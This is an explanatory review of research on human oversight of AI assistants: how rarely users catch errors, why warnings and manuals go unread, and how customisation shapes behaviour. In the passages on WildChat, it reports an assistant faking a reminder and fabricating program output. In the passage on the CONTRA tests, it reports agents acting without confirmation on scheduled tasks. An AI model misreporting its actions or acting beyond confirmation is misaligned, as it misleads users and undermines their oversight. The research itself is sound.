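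Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when an assistant gives a tempting wrong answer. They randomly assigned 359 people to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, either alone or with an optional AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
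|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and correct | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Access to it raised their average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident.

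The 79.8% is probably higher than it would be for errors in general. Many people would have reached this experiment's wrong answers unaided, so the chatbot often confirmed a mistake instead of introducing it. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, though that average includes people who never opened the chatbot.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a milder effect on 122 questions, 76 of which the AI had answered wrongly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and did not change it significantly where the AI was wrong. But when people saw the AI's outputs directly, they adopted its incorrect answers more often than not.

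### Business users checking an AI's analysis

Studies that use puzzles do not show whether people notice wrong results when they know the subject and are trying to find fault. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with participants who worked in marketing, sales or business development. All of them used marketing data at work at least monthly, and none had professional experience in programming or data science.

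The first survey had 10 participants and eight tasks, based on 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for an imaginary television company. The tasks were questions a manager might ask, such as why sales suddenly peaked on certain dates or how discounts affected sales. For each task, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, wrote and ran code and then explained its method and results. Participants saw only the explanation, which the researchers had checked against the code and edited where necessary. They had to restate the method in their own words and then list any shortcomings.

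Virk and Liu warned participants in a highlighted note on every task that the AI often made mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. They also offered the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee. Even so, participants did not reliably find any of the flaws, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision.

Participants needed no technical knowledge to spot many of these flaws. In one task, the AI had to work out how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Half of the participants noticed. In another, the AI looked for the best level of spending only within the range that the company had already tried, and nobody objected. When it explained the peaks in sales without considering holidays, most participants missed the omission, though anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales. Participants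 were generally better at criticising what the explanation contained than at noticing what it left out, as people are with spreadsheets.

A second survey, with 18 new participants, tested two changes to the explanations. Each person saw four explanations broken into separate steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step, so nine people saw each version of each task. With separate steps, eight out of nine noticed that the AI had tried only one price, compared with five out of ten in the first survey. When the explanation also listed alternatives, four out of nine noticed.

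The improvement from five in ten to eight in nine is weak evidence that clearer formatting helps. If formatting had no effect, an improvement at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in eleven. This flaw was also the only one for which formatting alone made a substantial difference, and the second survey's explanations were newly generated, so they differed in more than formatting. Participants who saw alternatives found the most flaws in four of the eight tasks, but usually not the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. Virk and Liu suggest that alternatives may make people think harder in general, and call this early evidence.

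The study has limits besides its small samples. Llama-3.1-70B is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The study had no comparison group of data analysts, who might also have missed some. A participant who wrote nothing about a flaw may have seen it and thought it too minor to list. Still, the people in the first survey had a warning, a financial incentive and relevant experience, and most users have no more than one of these when they read an assistant's answer.

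Experts miss planted AI errors too. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system for rating teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of the planted errors. The rate rose from 29% for the smallest errors to 55% for the largest.

People do notice visible failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, defective in a way that made the automatic checks fail, or defective but still able to pass them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when a check failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect while remaining highly confident. Many ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it.

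### Failures without a complaint

These experiments involve small groups and artificial tasks. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for the same problem in ordinary use. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT models. Users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, classified 62,557 as containing a failure, including wrong answers and answers that missed what the user wanted.

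| Kind of failure | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Visible: the user reacted to the problem | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed: the user reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |
| Invisible: the user gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |

A company that counted only complaints and corrections would therefore miss most of the failures in these conversations. Whether the users also missed them is a separate question. Potts and Sudhof assume they did when they define an invisible failure for the model as one where the user "did not catch it or react to it" and leaves with a false sense of success. Someone reading a transcript can see that a user didn't react, but usually can't tell whether the user noticed the failure.

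A user who recognises a poor answer and closes the window leaves the same record as one who believes it. The first user may have gone to a search engine or started again with a better request. WildChat had no user accounts and treated each conversation as separate, so a second attempt would appear as a new conversation, and the first would still look like a silent failure. O'Brien and colleagues, who studied programming conversations from the same collection, point out that researchers cannot establish from logs what a user believed. Some people make impossible requests just to see what happens.

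The most common failure pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the user leaves the conversation with the problem unresolved. They describe it as the hardest pattern to identify "because the absence of a signal IS the signal". A user who walks away may well have noticed that something was wrong. Two other common patterns are closer to a silent error. In one, the AI confidently gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. In the other, it gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask.

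Conversation length matters even more. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so could not react to a failure within the conversation. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share of failures falls to 50%. For the overall figure to reach 79%, single-message conversations must account for at least 58% of all failures. Much of the 79% therefore reflects how often people send one message and leave.

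The 50% figure is better evidence of what users notice, because these users had at least one chance to object and did so in half of the failed conversations. It is still imperfect, because users don't answer the last reply in a conversation, even if they notice an error in it.

The study relied on AI models to judge whether a conversation contained a failure. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read conversations directly and classified them, they agreed 86% of the time on whether there was a failure and of what kind. They agreed only 49% of the time on whether a conversation was a walkaway, which is barely better than chance given how often each answer occurred. Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each turn for signals such as a factual error or a frustrated user, and Claude and GPT-5.4 classified the conversation from a summary of those tags without reading the conversation itself.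 Agreement on failures rose to 94%. But two models given the same summary will tend to agree even if it is wrong, and none of these figures compares the models with people, so the 62,557 figure is best read as a rough estimate.

The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%. This is good evidence that the models improved, though Opus 4.6 was now judging its own replies and those of similarly capable models, and may have missed errors it would also make.

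They also report that the vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but no user saw the new replies, so nobody could have complained about them. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people today notice a larger or smaller share of an assistant's errors.

### Whether better assistants make people check less

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said they always did. These figures are self-reported and probably too high. Some people said they had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the results, which is a reason to expect the share who check to fall. About 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they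 knew, which misses errors that seem plausible to them.

Dissanayake and colleagues heard the same from 12 regular users in interviews before their experiment. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another had become more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Both were responding to the errors they had noticed, but the AI may have made others.

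The kind of error therefore matters as well as the number. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people lost more confidence in a model's accuracy after it failed at something easy than at something hard. If assistants stop making silly mistakes before subtle ones, users will no longer see the errors that made them cautious, and the remaining errors will be the ones they are least likely to find.

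Even people who keep checking may find a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It occurs in visual searches, such as the search for rare abnormal cells in blood images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). When nearly every image is normal, people answer "normal" more readily and miss more of the abnormal ones. Because everyone sees the same low rate, they tend to err in the same direction, so adding checkers helps less than it otherwise would. Nobody has established that the effect occurs when people read an assistant's answers, but in both tasks the checker nearly always finds nothing wrong.

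Helping users check answers can also backfire. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that AI-written explanations let people assess answers faster without reducing their overall accuracy, but also seemed to increase trust in the AI that gave the answers. The study suggests a possible cycle in which people accept more answers, conclude that the AI is accurate and then examine its answers less critically.

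Users can check less without leaving more errors undetected if the assistant becomes accurate enough. If a share *e* of answers is wrong and users detect a share *d* of the wrong ones, the share of answers with an undetected error is *e* × (1 − *d*). When an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and users catch 60% of its errors, 4% of answers contain an undetected error. If users stopped checking altogether, that share would fall to 2% with an assistant that is wrong 2% of the time, but rise to 5% with one that is wrong 5% of the time.

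In Potts and Sudhof's figures, the failure rate fell by about three quarters. Even if users caught none of the new failures, they would be left with more undetected failures per request only if they had caught more than 76% of the old ones. Few of the detection rates above are that high, so better models have probably reduced undetected errors on the same requests. But people give a more reliable assistant more work, and more important work, so undetected errors may do them more harm overall even if there are fewer per answer.

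Checking less is also sensible in some cases, because checking takes time, and catching an occasional mistake in a birthday message or a list of film suggestions may not be worth that time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which reviews earlier work on reliance, warns that rejecting correct answers can be as harmful as accepting wrong ones. It also describes a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse, so people sometimes check less even when accuracy matters.

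A high error rate alone does not keep people alert either. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and most people who consulted it followed the wrong answers anyway. In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned money for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither the money nor the feedback. Because the experiment combined the two, it cannot show which made the difference. Even with both, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers more often than they rejected them.

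## Why instructions and warnings go unread

Software companies usually try to prevent users' mistakes with written guidance, such as manuals, help pages and on-screen warnings. This works only if people read the guidance and then act differently. Studies of older software found that many people avoid reading it, and experiments with AI assistants suggest that even warnings people notice may have little effect.

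### Production bias and assimilation bias

The best-known explanation comes from the IBM researchers John Carroll and Mary Beth Rosson. Their *Paradox of the Active User* (1987) drew on studies of people learning and using word processors. Learners often started typing without working through the instructions, then tried to figure out what had happened when something went wrong.

Production bias is the tendency to put getting a result ahead of learning the system. Someone writing a letter wants to finish it, and reading the manual doesn't add to the letter, so she starts before she knows enough to do it well. The bias persists because once she has a clumsy method that works, she has little reason to look for a better one. Suppose a feature takes 30 minutes to learn and saves her 30 seconds a day. She would make up the learning time in 60 working days, but on any given day, using the clumsy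 method is quicker than learning the feature.

Assimilation bias is the tendency to understand a new system through one the person already knows. People learning word processors often compared them to typewriters. This helped them understand most of the keyboard immediately but misled them about the space bar. A typewriter's space bar moves along the line without changing what is already on the page, while a word processor's inserts a space or, in some modes, replaces a letter. People who think they already know what the space bar does won't look it up.

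The two biases reinforce each other. People who skip the instructions have only past experience to go on, and if that experience seems to explain everything, they see no need for instructions.

Carroll and Rosson saw these biases as a trade-off for designers rather than defects that better design could remove, because the same tendencies that cause the mistakes also make learning possible. People learn a system largely by using it for something they care about, and they make sense of it by relating it to something they know. A designer could force beginners through a tutorial first, but the tutorial would lack the motivation that writing a real letter provides. A designer could also avoid any resemblance to a typewriter, but then beginners would not know where to start.

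### How many people read the manual

For *What users say they want in documentation*, Novick and Ward (2006) interviewed a varied group of 25 people about the help systems they used at work. The interviewees generally avoided both printed manuals and online help. Few had a paper manual for the programs they used most, and none complained about that. They were more likely to open online help than a manual, but just as likely to ask a colleague or experiment on their own.

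The interviewees left the help unread partly out of impatience, but they also had trouble thinking of the right search terms, and the explanations they found often disappointed them. They wanted documentation that was easy to navigate and pitched at the right level. Some had evidently tried the help and decided it wasn't worth the time.

People seem to treat products at home similarly. For *Life is too short to RTFM* (2016), Blackler, Gomez and colleagues gave questionnaires to 170 people over seven years and followed another 15 through diaries and interviews in two six-month studies. Most people did not read manuals, and most did not use all the features of products they owned and used regularly. Younger people were less likely to read manuals than middle-aged and older people, and more educated people were less likely to read them than less educated people.

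Van Loggem (2014) makes the contrary case in *'Nobody reads the documentation'*, listing ten earlier results in which 57% to 99% of people reported consulting some kind of documentation. She also questioned 69 Dutch students and 30 professionals at a company that makes software for interpreting seismic data. Each person imagined four situations in which they might need to know how a program worked. For each situation, they could divide up to eight tokens among six sources of information, with at most two per source. The supplied instructions, the help system and a shop-bought book counted as documentation. The other sources were the web, asking somebody, and "other".

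| | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Spent at least one token on documentation | 88% | 100% |
| Documentation's share of the tokens they spent | 26% | 40% |
| Documentation's share of all the tokens they had | 11% | 20% |

The top row supports van Loggem's conclusion that software users do read the documentation. But she acknowledges that such high percentages are easy to obtain and not very meaningful, because almost everyone will choose any given source at least once. Someone with no preference among the six sources would have put half their tokens on documentation, but both groups put less there. Both put the most tokens on the web, followed by asking somebody, which van Loggem attributes to a preference for sources that take little effort. The tokens also record what people imagined they would do, whereas Novick and Ward's interviewees described their actual work.

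Some people do read documentation, but it is usually not the first thing they turn to. That may be good enough for a visible problem, such as a printer that won't print, because the user knows to look for help. But when an error is silent, users have no reason to open the manual. A page explaining that a spreadsheet's SUM function ignores numbers stored as text will not help an accountant who thinks her total is correct.

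### What people assume an assistant can do

Users of an assistant that accepts requests in ordinary language still have to know what it can do, even though it may seem to need no manual. O'Brien and colleagues searched WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof also used, for users' mistaken assumptions about what the assistant could do. The WildChat service's technical setup is public. It handled only text, could not open web pages or run code, and kept nothing from one conversation to the next. A user who asked it to read a web page was therefore asking for something it could not do.

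In the extended 2026 version of their study, the researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that included Python code. They used AI models to search for requests that seemed to assume the assistant had one of eight abilities it lacked, and at least one researcher then read each conversation the models flagged. After removing duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, the researchers had 754 conversations, of which 450 contained at least one such request.

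| What the user seemed to assume | Example of a request | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| It can read web pages | Learn from the documentation at this link | 221 |
| It works like a calculator | Compute this integral | 85 |
| It can run code | Run this program and test whether it works | 84 |
| It can produce pictures, plots or sound | Draw a graph of this function | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | Redo the problem you solved previously | 8 |
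| It can act on the user's computer | Copy the code to my clipboard | 7 |
| It knows about the latest software | Update this code for the newest version | 6 |
| It obeys a command to reset the chat | "clear" | 5 |

Some conversations appear in more than one row. The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened, and the true share is probably higher because the models may have missed some. At an earlier stage, the team read 500 randomly chosen conversations and marked 50, or 10%, but they were using looser categories and agreed on them less often. Some users may only have been testing the assistant.

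Assimilation bias would explain many of these requests. Typing "clear" in a command window wipes the screen, and the people who typed it to the assistant seem to have expected the same. Someone who pastes in a link is treating the assistant as a browser. One user who returned to an unfinished program insisted, "i gave you the script already", as one might to a colleague who had been there the day before. People could also carry over expectations from other assistants. OpenAI began offering a Python interpreter to paying ChatGPT users in 2023, so a person could correctly believe that ChatGPT runs Python and expect the same of an assistant that looked much like it.

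A typist who misunderstood the space bar would see her text move, but the WildChat assistant often gave users no sign that they had misunderstood what it could do. O'Brien and colleagues found that it plainly said it could not do something in only 30.7% of the 450 conversations, though their count may have missed indirect refusals. In others it pretended to comply. When one user asked for a reminder to call somebody in two days, the assistant confirmed that it had set one for 2pm, though it could not set reminders. Another user gave it eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. It wrote a program to find out and displayed supposed output that included two numbers not on the list.

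The assistant refused most often when it was hardest to pretend it could do the task. It refused in 62.9% of the conversations about pictures, plots and sound, but in only 25.3% of those about web pages. Users at 144 internet addresses assumed that it had web access, and at 26 of those addresses (18%) this happened in more than one conversation. By contrast, the 62 conversations requesting pictures, plots or sound each came from a different address. This suggests that people drop a mistaken belief when they can see that it is wrong. But users who were refused a picture may instead have left for another service, which would produce the same record.

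Many assistants can now search the web, run code and remember earlier chats, so the beliefs in the table are often correct. But whether they are correct depends on the product, subscription and settings, and an empty text box looks the same whether or not the assistant has these abilities.

### What on-screen warnings change

ChatGPT has a notice below its text box that it can make mistakes. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that displayed its warning only on the login page, so users saw it before they had received any answers. Warnings within answers have become rare, at least for health questions. According to eMarketer's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings*, researchers who tested about 15 AI models found that only 1% of the 2025 answers included a statement that the AI was not qualified to give medical guidance. The researchers did not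 count advice to see a doctor as such a statement.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning in ChatGPT's own wording on 186 medical students. Each student read three cases, deliberately made ambiguous between two diagnoses, and chose a diagnosis for each. The student then saw an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis and could switch. Students who saw a prominent warning switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

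The title of that study overstates its results. The estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have halved the odds of switching or more than doubled them. The students also gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people give an adviser in similar experiments, so the warning had little trust to reduce. Because both diagnoses were defensible, the experiment could not show whether a warning helps people reject wrong advice specifically. Many medical students in the national survey *Medical Student Experiences With ChatGPT* were less wary, saying that they double-checked or edited ChatGPT's answers half the time or less.

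Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, did find a benefit from a warning. They had 400 people answer two difficult logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and then answered again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. This group was better than the group without a reminder at following good advice while rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jar estimates. The reminder did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task.

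Even the benefit on the logic questions may not last. Half of the participants finished in under ten minutes, and each person saw the reminder only four times. People who use an assistant every day see the same notice hundreds of times, and Bo and colleagues warn that they may learn to ignore it, as people do with repeated false alarms.

A warning can also change what people think of an assistant without much changing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as justified. Researchers call such flattery and excessive agreement sycophancy. Some participants saw no label, while others saw a banner above the chat throughout. One version of the banner only identified the chatbot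 as AI, a second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger banners made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, so at least some participants must have read them. But the banners didn't much change how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to make amends.

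The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The stronger banners lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant drop. They lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09. Those drops were nearly as large but not significant, and the true effect could be as big as 0.2. The banners may therefore have slightly weakened the effect of the flattery, though the experiment makes a large reduction unlikely.

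In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this kind of research and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. Production bias may explain this, because users who follow a general warning have to do extra work on every answer without knowing which ones need it. Virk and Liu's participants had a highlighted warning on every task and still missed flaws in the AI's analysis.

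Links to sources make answers easier to check, and they seem to help more than instructions or warnings. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contained a visible contradiction. Explanations in general made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

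### Asking the assistant about itself

Usage policies, memory settings and published guidelines on how an assistant should behave contain information that the text box doesn't show. If people treat these pages like manuals, most will look at them only after a problem, if at all. But users can also ask the assistant. This takes a few seconds and avoids the difficulties Novick and Ward's interviewees had with help systems, because users don't have to guess the right search term and can ask for a simpler explanation.

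The assistant's answers about what it can do may be wrong, though. One WildChat user shared links to two data files and asked for a comparison. The assistant asked for the files as attachments, but when the user asked how to attach them, it said it could not receive files. Another user, playing a chess-like game, told the assistant to call a random function to choose the moves. It said the function had returned a 3, and said its numbers were "purely hypothetical examples" only after the user had questioned it over several messages. Even when the assistant correctly said it couldn't do something, some users insisted that it could. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this may be a rational response to a system that the user knows can make things up.

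Newer models do not appear to have much better self-knowledge. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested whether models' descriptions of their own behaviour predicted what they did. A model's answers about itself had a predictive score of 0.24, while the average of other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Averaging may explain some of that gap, because it evens out errors in individual answers. In another comparison that avoids this problem, each model's self-description fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than it fitted other models' behaviour. The most advanced models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying which tendencies were their own.

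So a user who asks an assistant how often it gets percentages wrong may get a reasonable description of AI assistants in general, worded as if it were about that assistant, and will have no way to tell from the reply.

Questions about features and settings are easier to answer well, because the company can give the assistant an up-to-date list of its tools or let it search the help pages. In effect, the assistant reads the manual for the user. But the user often can't tell whether it has read the manual or is guessing from what assistants can usually do.

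Companies also use assistants to answer questions about their own rules, which carries the same risk. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the airline argued the chatbot was a separate entity. A tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible.

Users can also test an ability instead of asking about it, but an easy test may be uninformative. A few people in WildChat typed sums such as 9 + 10. A language model can answer these from patterns in its training text, so a correct reply does not show that it has a calculator. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers would be a better test, if the user checks the answer on a calculator.

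## How users change a system's behaviour by customising it

Many systems let users save a template, a filter or a standing instruction that changes how the system behaves from then on. Researchers call this customisation. Unlike an ordinary request, which affects one answer, a customisation stays in effect after the user who made it has forgotten about it, and it often affects people who had no part in creating it.

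### What prompts people to customise

The most detailed early evidence comes from Project Athena, a network of more than 1,000 workstations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied 51 of its staff, from secretaries to systems programmers, over four months. They could change menus, fonts, keyboard shortcuts and much else without writing code. Mackay had them show her their settings files and explain when and why they had made each change.

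The two most common reasons for customising, each given by 43% of the staff, were that they had noticed themselves repeating the same steps and that they wanted the old behaviour back after an upgrade. Staff also customised to fix something that had become too annoying (41%) or because they had seen something they liked on a colleague's screen (39%). The main obstacles were lack of time (63%) and the difficulty of making the change (33%). By lack of time, people often meant that they were unwilling to risk losing an unknown amount of it. Mackay gives the example of someone with a report due at 5pm. A customisation that might save her 20 minutes is not worth trying if it might also go wrong and leave her with no report. Not customising is good judgement in her case, though it also looks like production bias.

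People were most likely to customise software when they had just started using it and knew least about it. All 51 users studied made up for this lack of knowledge by borrowing some or all of their customisation files from colleagues. A borrowed file was less likely to break anything because a colleague had already spent time getting it to work.

People can customise an AI assistant in ordinary language, which should make the change easier, but they still have to find the time. Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, surveyed 1,071 people who had used products such as ChatGPT. Only 213, or one in five, said they had customised an assistant in a lasting way. The true share may be higher, because the question referred to an "AI companion" and some people who had customised an assistant for work may have answered no.

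### What people copy along with a template

Mackay's *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990) traces how people borrowed files from one another. At a corporate research laboratory, 18 people used a program that sorted their email with if-then rules. One highly technical user wrote almost 100 rules. Several programmers added one or two of them to their own rules, but another colleague copied the whole set. He soon found that the rules did not suit him and stopped using the program for many months.

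At Athena, about ten of the 51 staff were what Mackay calls translators. They simplified the programmers' files to suit their colleagues' work, and they resembled the local experts at APEX. Few had technical training, so their files were more likely to contain errors, and they were also the most likely to give files to newcomers. Two translators' files caused problems for the people who received them. In one case a manager found the errors and told her staff to ignore the files, but she never told the person who had made them. Few managers knew that staff were exchanging files, and none knew how much.

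By contrast, Gantt and Nardi (1992), in *Gardeners and Gurus*, found that buggy shared code was not a problem among people who used computer-aided design software. They interviewed 24 people at seven companies. Users with little interest in programming relied on local experts' macros, which are short programs that carry out a series of commands, and some edited them or used them as templates for new ones. Gantt and Nardi attribute the lack of problems with bugs to the local experts' greater skill. Three of the companies had also made the local expert's role official, and these "gardeners" tested a colleague's macro, and changed it if necessary, before passing it on to the group. Interviews are weaker evidence than an audit would be, since people can't report bugs they haven't noticed, but testing before sharing is a plausible reason for the difference.

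Testing is better at finding code that fails than at finding an assumption that no longer holds. Nardi and Miller (1991), in *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, interviewed 11 spreadsheet users, including an accountant at an equipment manufacturer. Her manager prepared budget templates with the formulas already in place, and she and her staff filled in their own estimates. She attached memos to her spreadsheets listing the assumptions behind them because, as Nardi and Miller put it, a spreadsheet "does not fully expose all the assumptions in a model". For example, a budget might be divided by each department's revenue rather than its headcount. Executives who didn't understand a figure could phone her to ask. Someone who copies the file a year later without the memo will still divide the budget by revenue, but won't be able to tell that anyone chose to do it that way.

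The spreadsheet users checked each other's work. One finance manager inspected the formulas in his staff's spreadsheets and compared totals, but he had also written the template they all built on. His checks could reveal that one department's formula differed from the others', but they could miss a mistake in the template because it would make every department wrong in the same way.

Copied mistakes also add up faster than separate ones. Suppose eight departments estimate their overheads, and each is typically wrong by £10,000. If the errors are independent, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the total will typically be wrong by √8 × £10,000, or about £28,000. If all eight use a template that makes overheads £10,000 too low, the total will be £80,000 too low. But a shared mistake is easier to correct if everyone uses the same file. Some people at Athena linked to a colleague's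 file instead of copying it, so they automatically received every correction and any new mistakes.

### Four ways to customise an assistant

When a user customises an assistant, the product usually stores some text and adds it to what the language model reads before answering, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Configurable AI Coding Assistants* (Koshchenko, Zakharov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the settings of five popular products, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

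| Method | What the user writes | When the model reads it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Preferences, such as "keep answers short" | With each request in the conversations they cover | Until the user changes them |
| Stored memory | A request to remember something, or nothing at all if the assistant saves details itself | In later conversations, in full or in part | Until someone deletes or replaces it |
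| Shared custom assistant | Instructions, often with reference files and a choice of tools | Whenever anyone uses that assistant | Until its creator changes or withdraws it |
| Instruction files for an agent | Notes on the user, the tools and any regular tasks | When the agent starts work, including at scheduled times | Until a person or the agent edits the file |

Standing instructions may cover a whole account or only one project. ChatGPT has both kinds, so two instructions written months apart can apply to the same request. When an assistant stores memories, the user may not have chosen the wording or even know that anything was saved.

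A shared custom assistant is the closest equivalent to a colleague's template. As with the linked files at Athena, when the creator edits the instructions, the change affects everyone who uses the assistant. But its users generally see a name and a short description instead of the instructions, whereas someone who inherits a spreadsheet template can click on a cell and read the formula.

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) describes the instruction files of OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email, messages and private files. Separate files contain the user's preferences, the agent's memory and personality, and a checklist of tasks for the agent to do at regular intervals without being asked. Together, these files make up the system prompt, the background text that a model reads alongside the user's requests.

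In tests by Nöther and colleagues, agents sometimes interpreted an ambiguous instruction in the most extreme way. They frequently left conflicts between a user's instructions and safety guidelines unresolved. They were also more likely to act without confirmation during a scheduled task than when a user had asked them directly. A user who has just made a request is probably watching, but there may be no one watching when a scheduled task begins. Because the researchers were looking for failures in a simulated environment, their results show what can go wrong but not how often it does in ordinary use.

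Even people who write good instructions may lose track of where they put them. Koshchenko and colleagues found that settings were scattered across account pages, menus, project files and the text of requests. They showed 56 professional developers a list of 33 possible settings. The developers rated most of them useful, but said they knew of the setting in their own tools in only about a third of responses. This figure is low partly because some of the 33 were proposals from research. Still, people who aren't professional developers probably know of fewer.

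The wording of users' instructions causes problems too. HackerNoon's *the future of chatbot customization*, a reposted Google Research paper, discusses people who wrote standing principles for a chatbot. Some of the principles were too vague to have any effect, and the chatbot applied others too strictly.

### An inbox that users changed by describing what they wanted

In *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems*, Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton (2026) gave eight people an email system that they could change by talking to it. Each person described a feature, and an AI agent wrote the code and added the feature to their inbox, where it stayed. The participants, who were aged 24 to 27 and mostly students, used the system with their own email for three days.

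Five of them built separate pages that gathered information from many emails: two newsletter readers, an apartment tracker, a job-application tracker and a list of tasks from a project-management program. Two built ways to pick out emails, one for robotics events and one for approaching deadlines. The last built automatic replies to routine questions from students.

Each of these closely resembled a feature the researchers had demonstrated on the first day, and the automatic replies were nearly identical to the demonstration. Participants adapted the examples to their own work, much as people at Athena had borrowed files. Whoever chooses the examples therefore has considerable influence over what users build.

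Few features were right the first time. One feature, a newsletter reader, began as a screen that did nothing and needed four rounds of changes on the first day. On the second day, six of the eight participants refined what they had built. When the agent got stuck, the researchers passed participants' requests to another coding tool, so the study is better evidence of what people want to change than of whether they can make those changes alone.

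Sreedhar and colleagues describe several risks, including features that did not work as their authors intended. The deadline feature, for example, sometimes promoted emails that contained no important deadline. Its author could see these mistakes and mark them as wrong. The feature also reminded him of several deadlines he had forgotten.

Filtering is more dangerous because a user may never see the mistake. Several participants had moved certain kinds of email into separate views, and some worried about missing a message about a cheap apartment or a job interview. The user who set up automatic replies for students reported not checking them, and so could not know whether the answers were correct.

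On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of their features at 3.75 on average, but their concern about missing important emails at only 1.88. Averages from eight people are rough, and perhaps few of them had much to lose. But a filter gives no warning when it wrongly hides an email, and three days is a short time to notice that one is missing. Participants expected to correct their features as they went along, but they could correct only the errors they noticed.

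### Why people forgive what they have customised

People may also judge a system more kindly when they have helped to shape it. *Exploring the Impact of User-Participated Customization in Experiencing Chatbot Failure* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a chatbot that made mistakes. According to Skjuve and colleagues, people who had customised the chatbot felt more ownership of it and were more forgiving of its failures. This is a single experiment in a short conference paper, but it fits an older result about forecasting.

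*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports three studies in which people with an incentive to forecast well could use either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. They were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. Tolerating its imperfections helped them because the algorithm was better than they were. The same tolerance does harm when the customisation causes the error, since a user who excuses a wrong answer has less reason to reread the instruction behind it.

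Skjuve and colleagues asked 169 people who had customised an assistant why they did it and what changed. About a quarter wanted answers they could trust, and some hoped to avoid constant checking. One had told the assistant to "double check and triple check" its answers against credible sources. Another estimated that a customised assistant was over 90% accurate. The researchers did not measure accuracy, and they warn that customisation may raise trust without improving accuracy. An assistant told to cite credible sources will probably produce answers that look better supported, whether or not they are.

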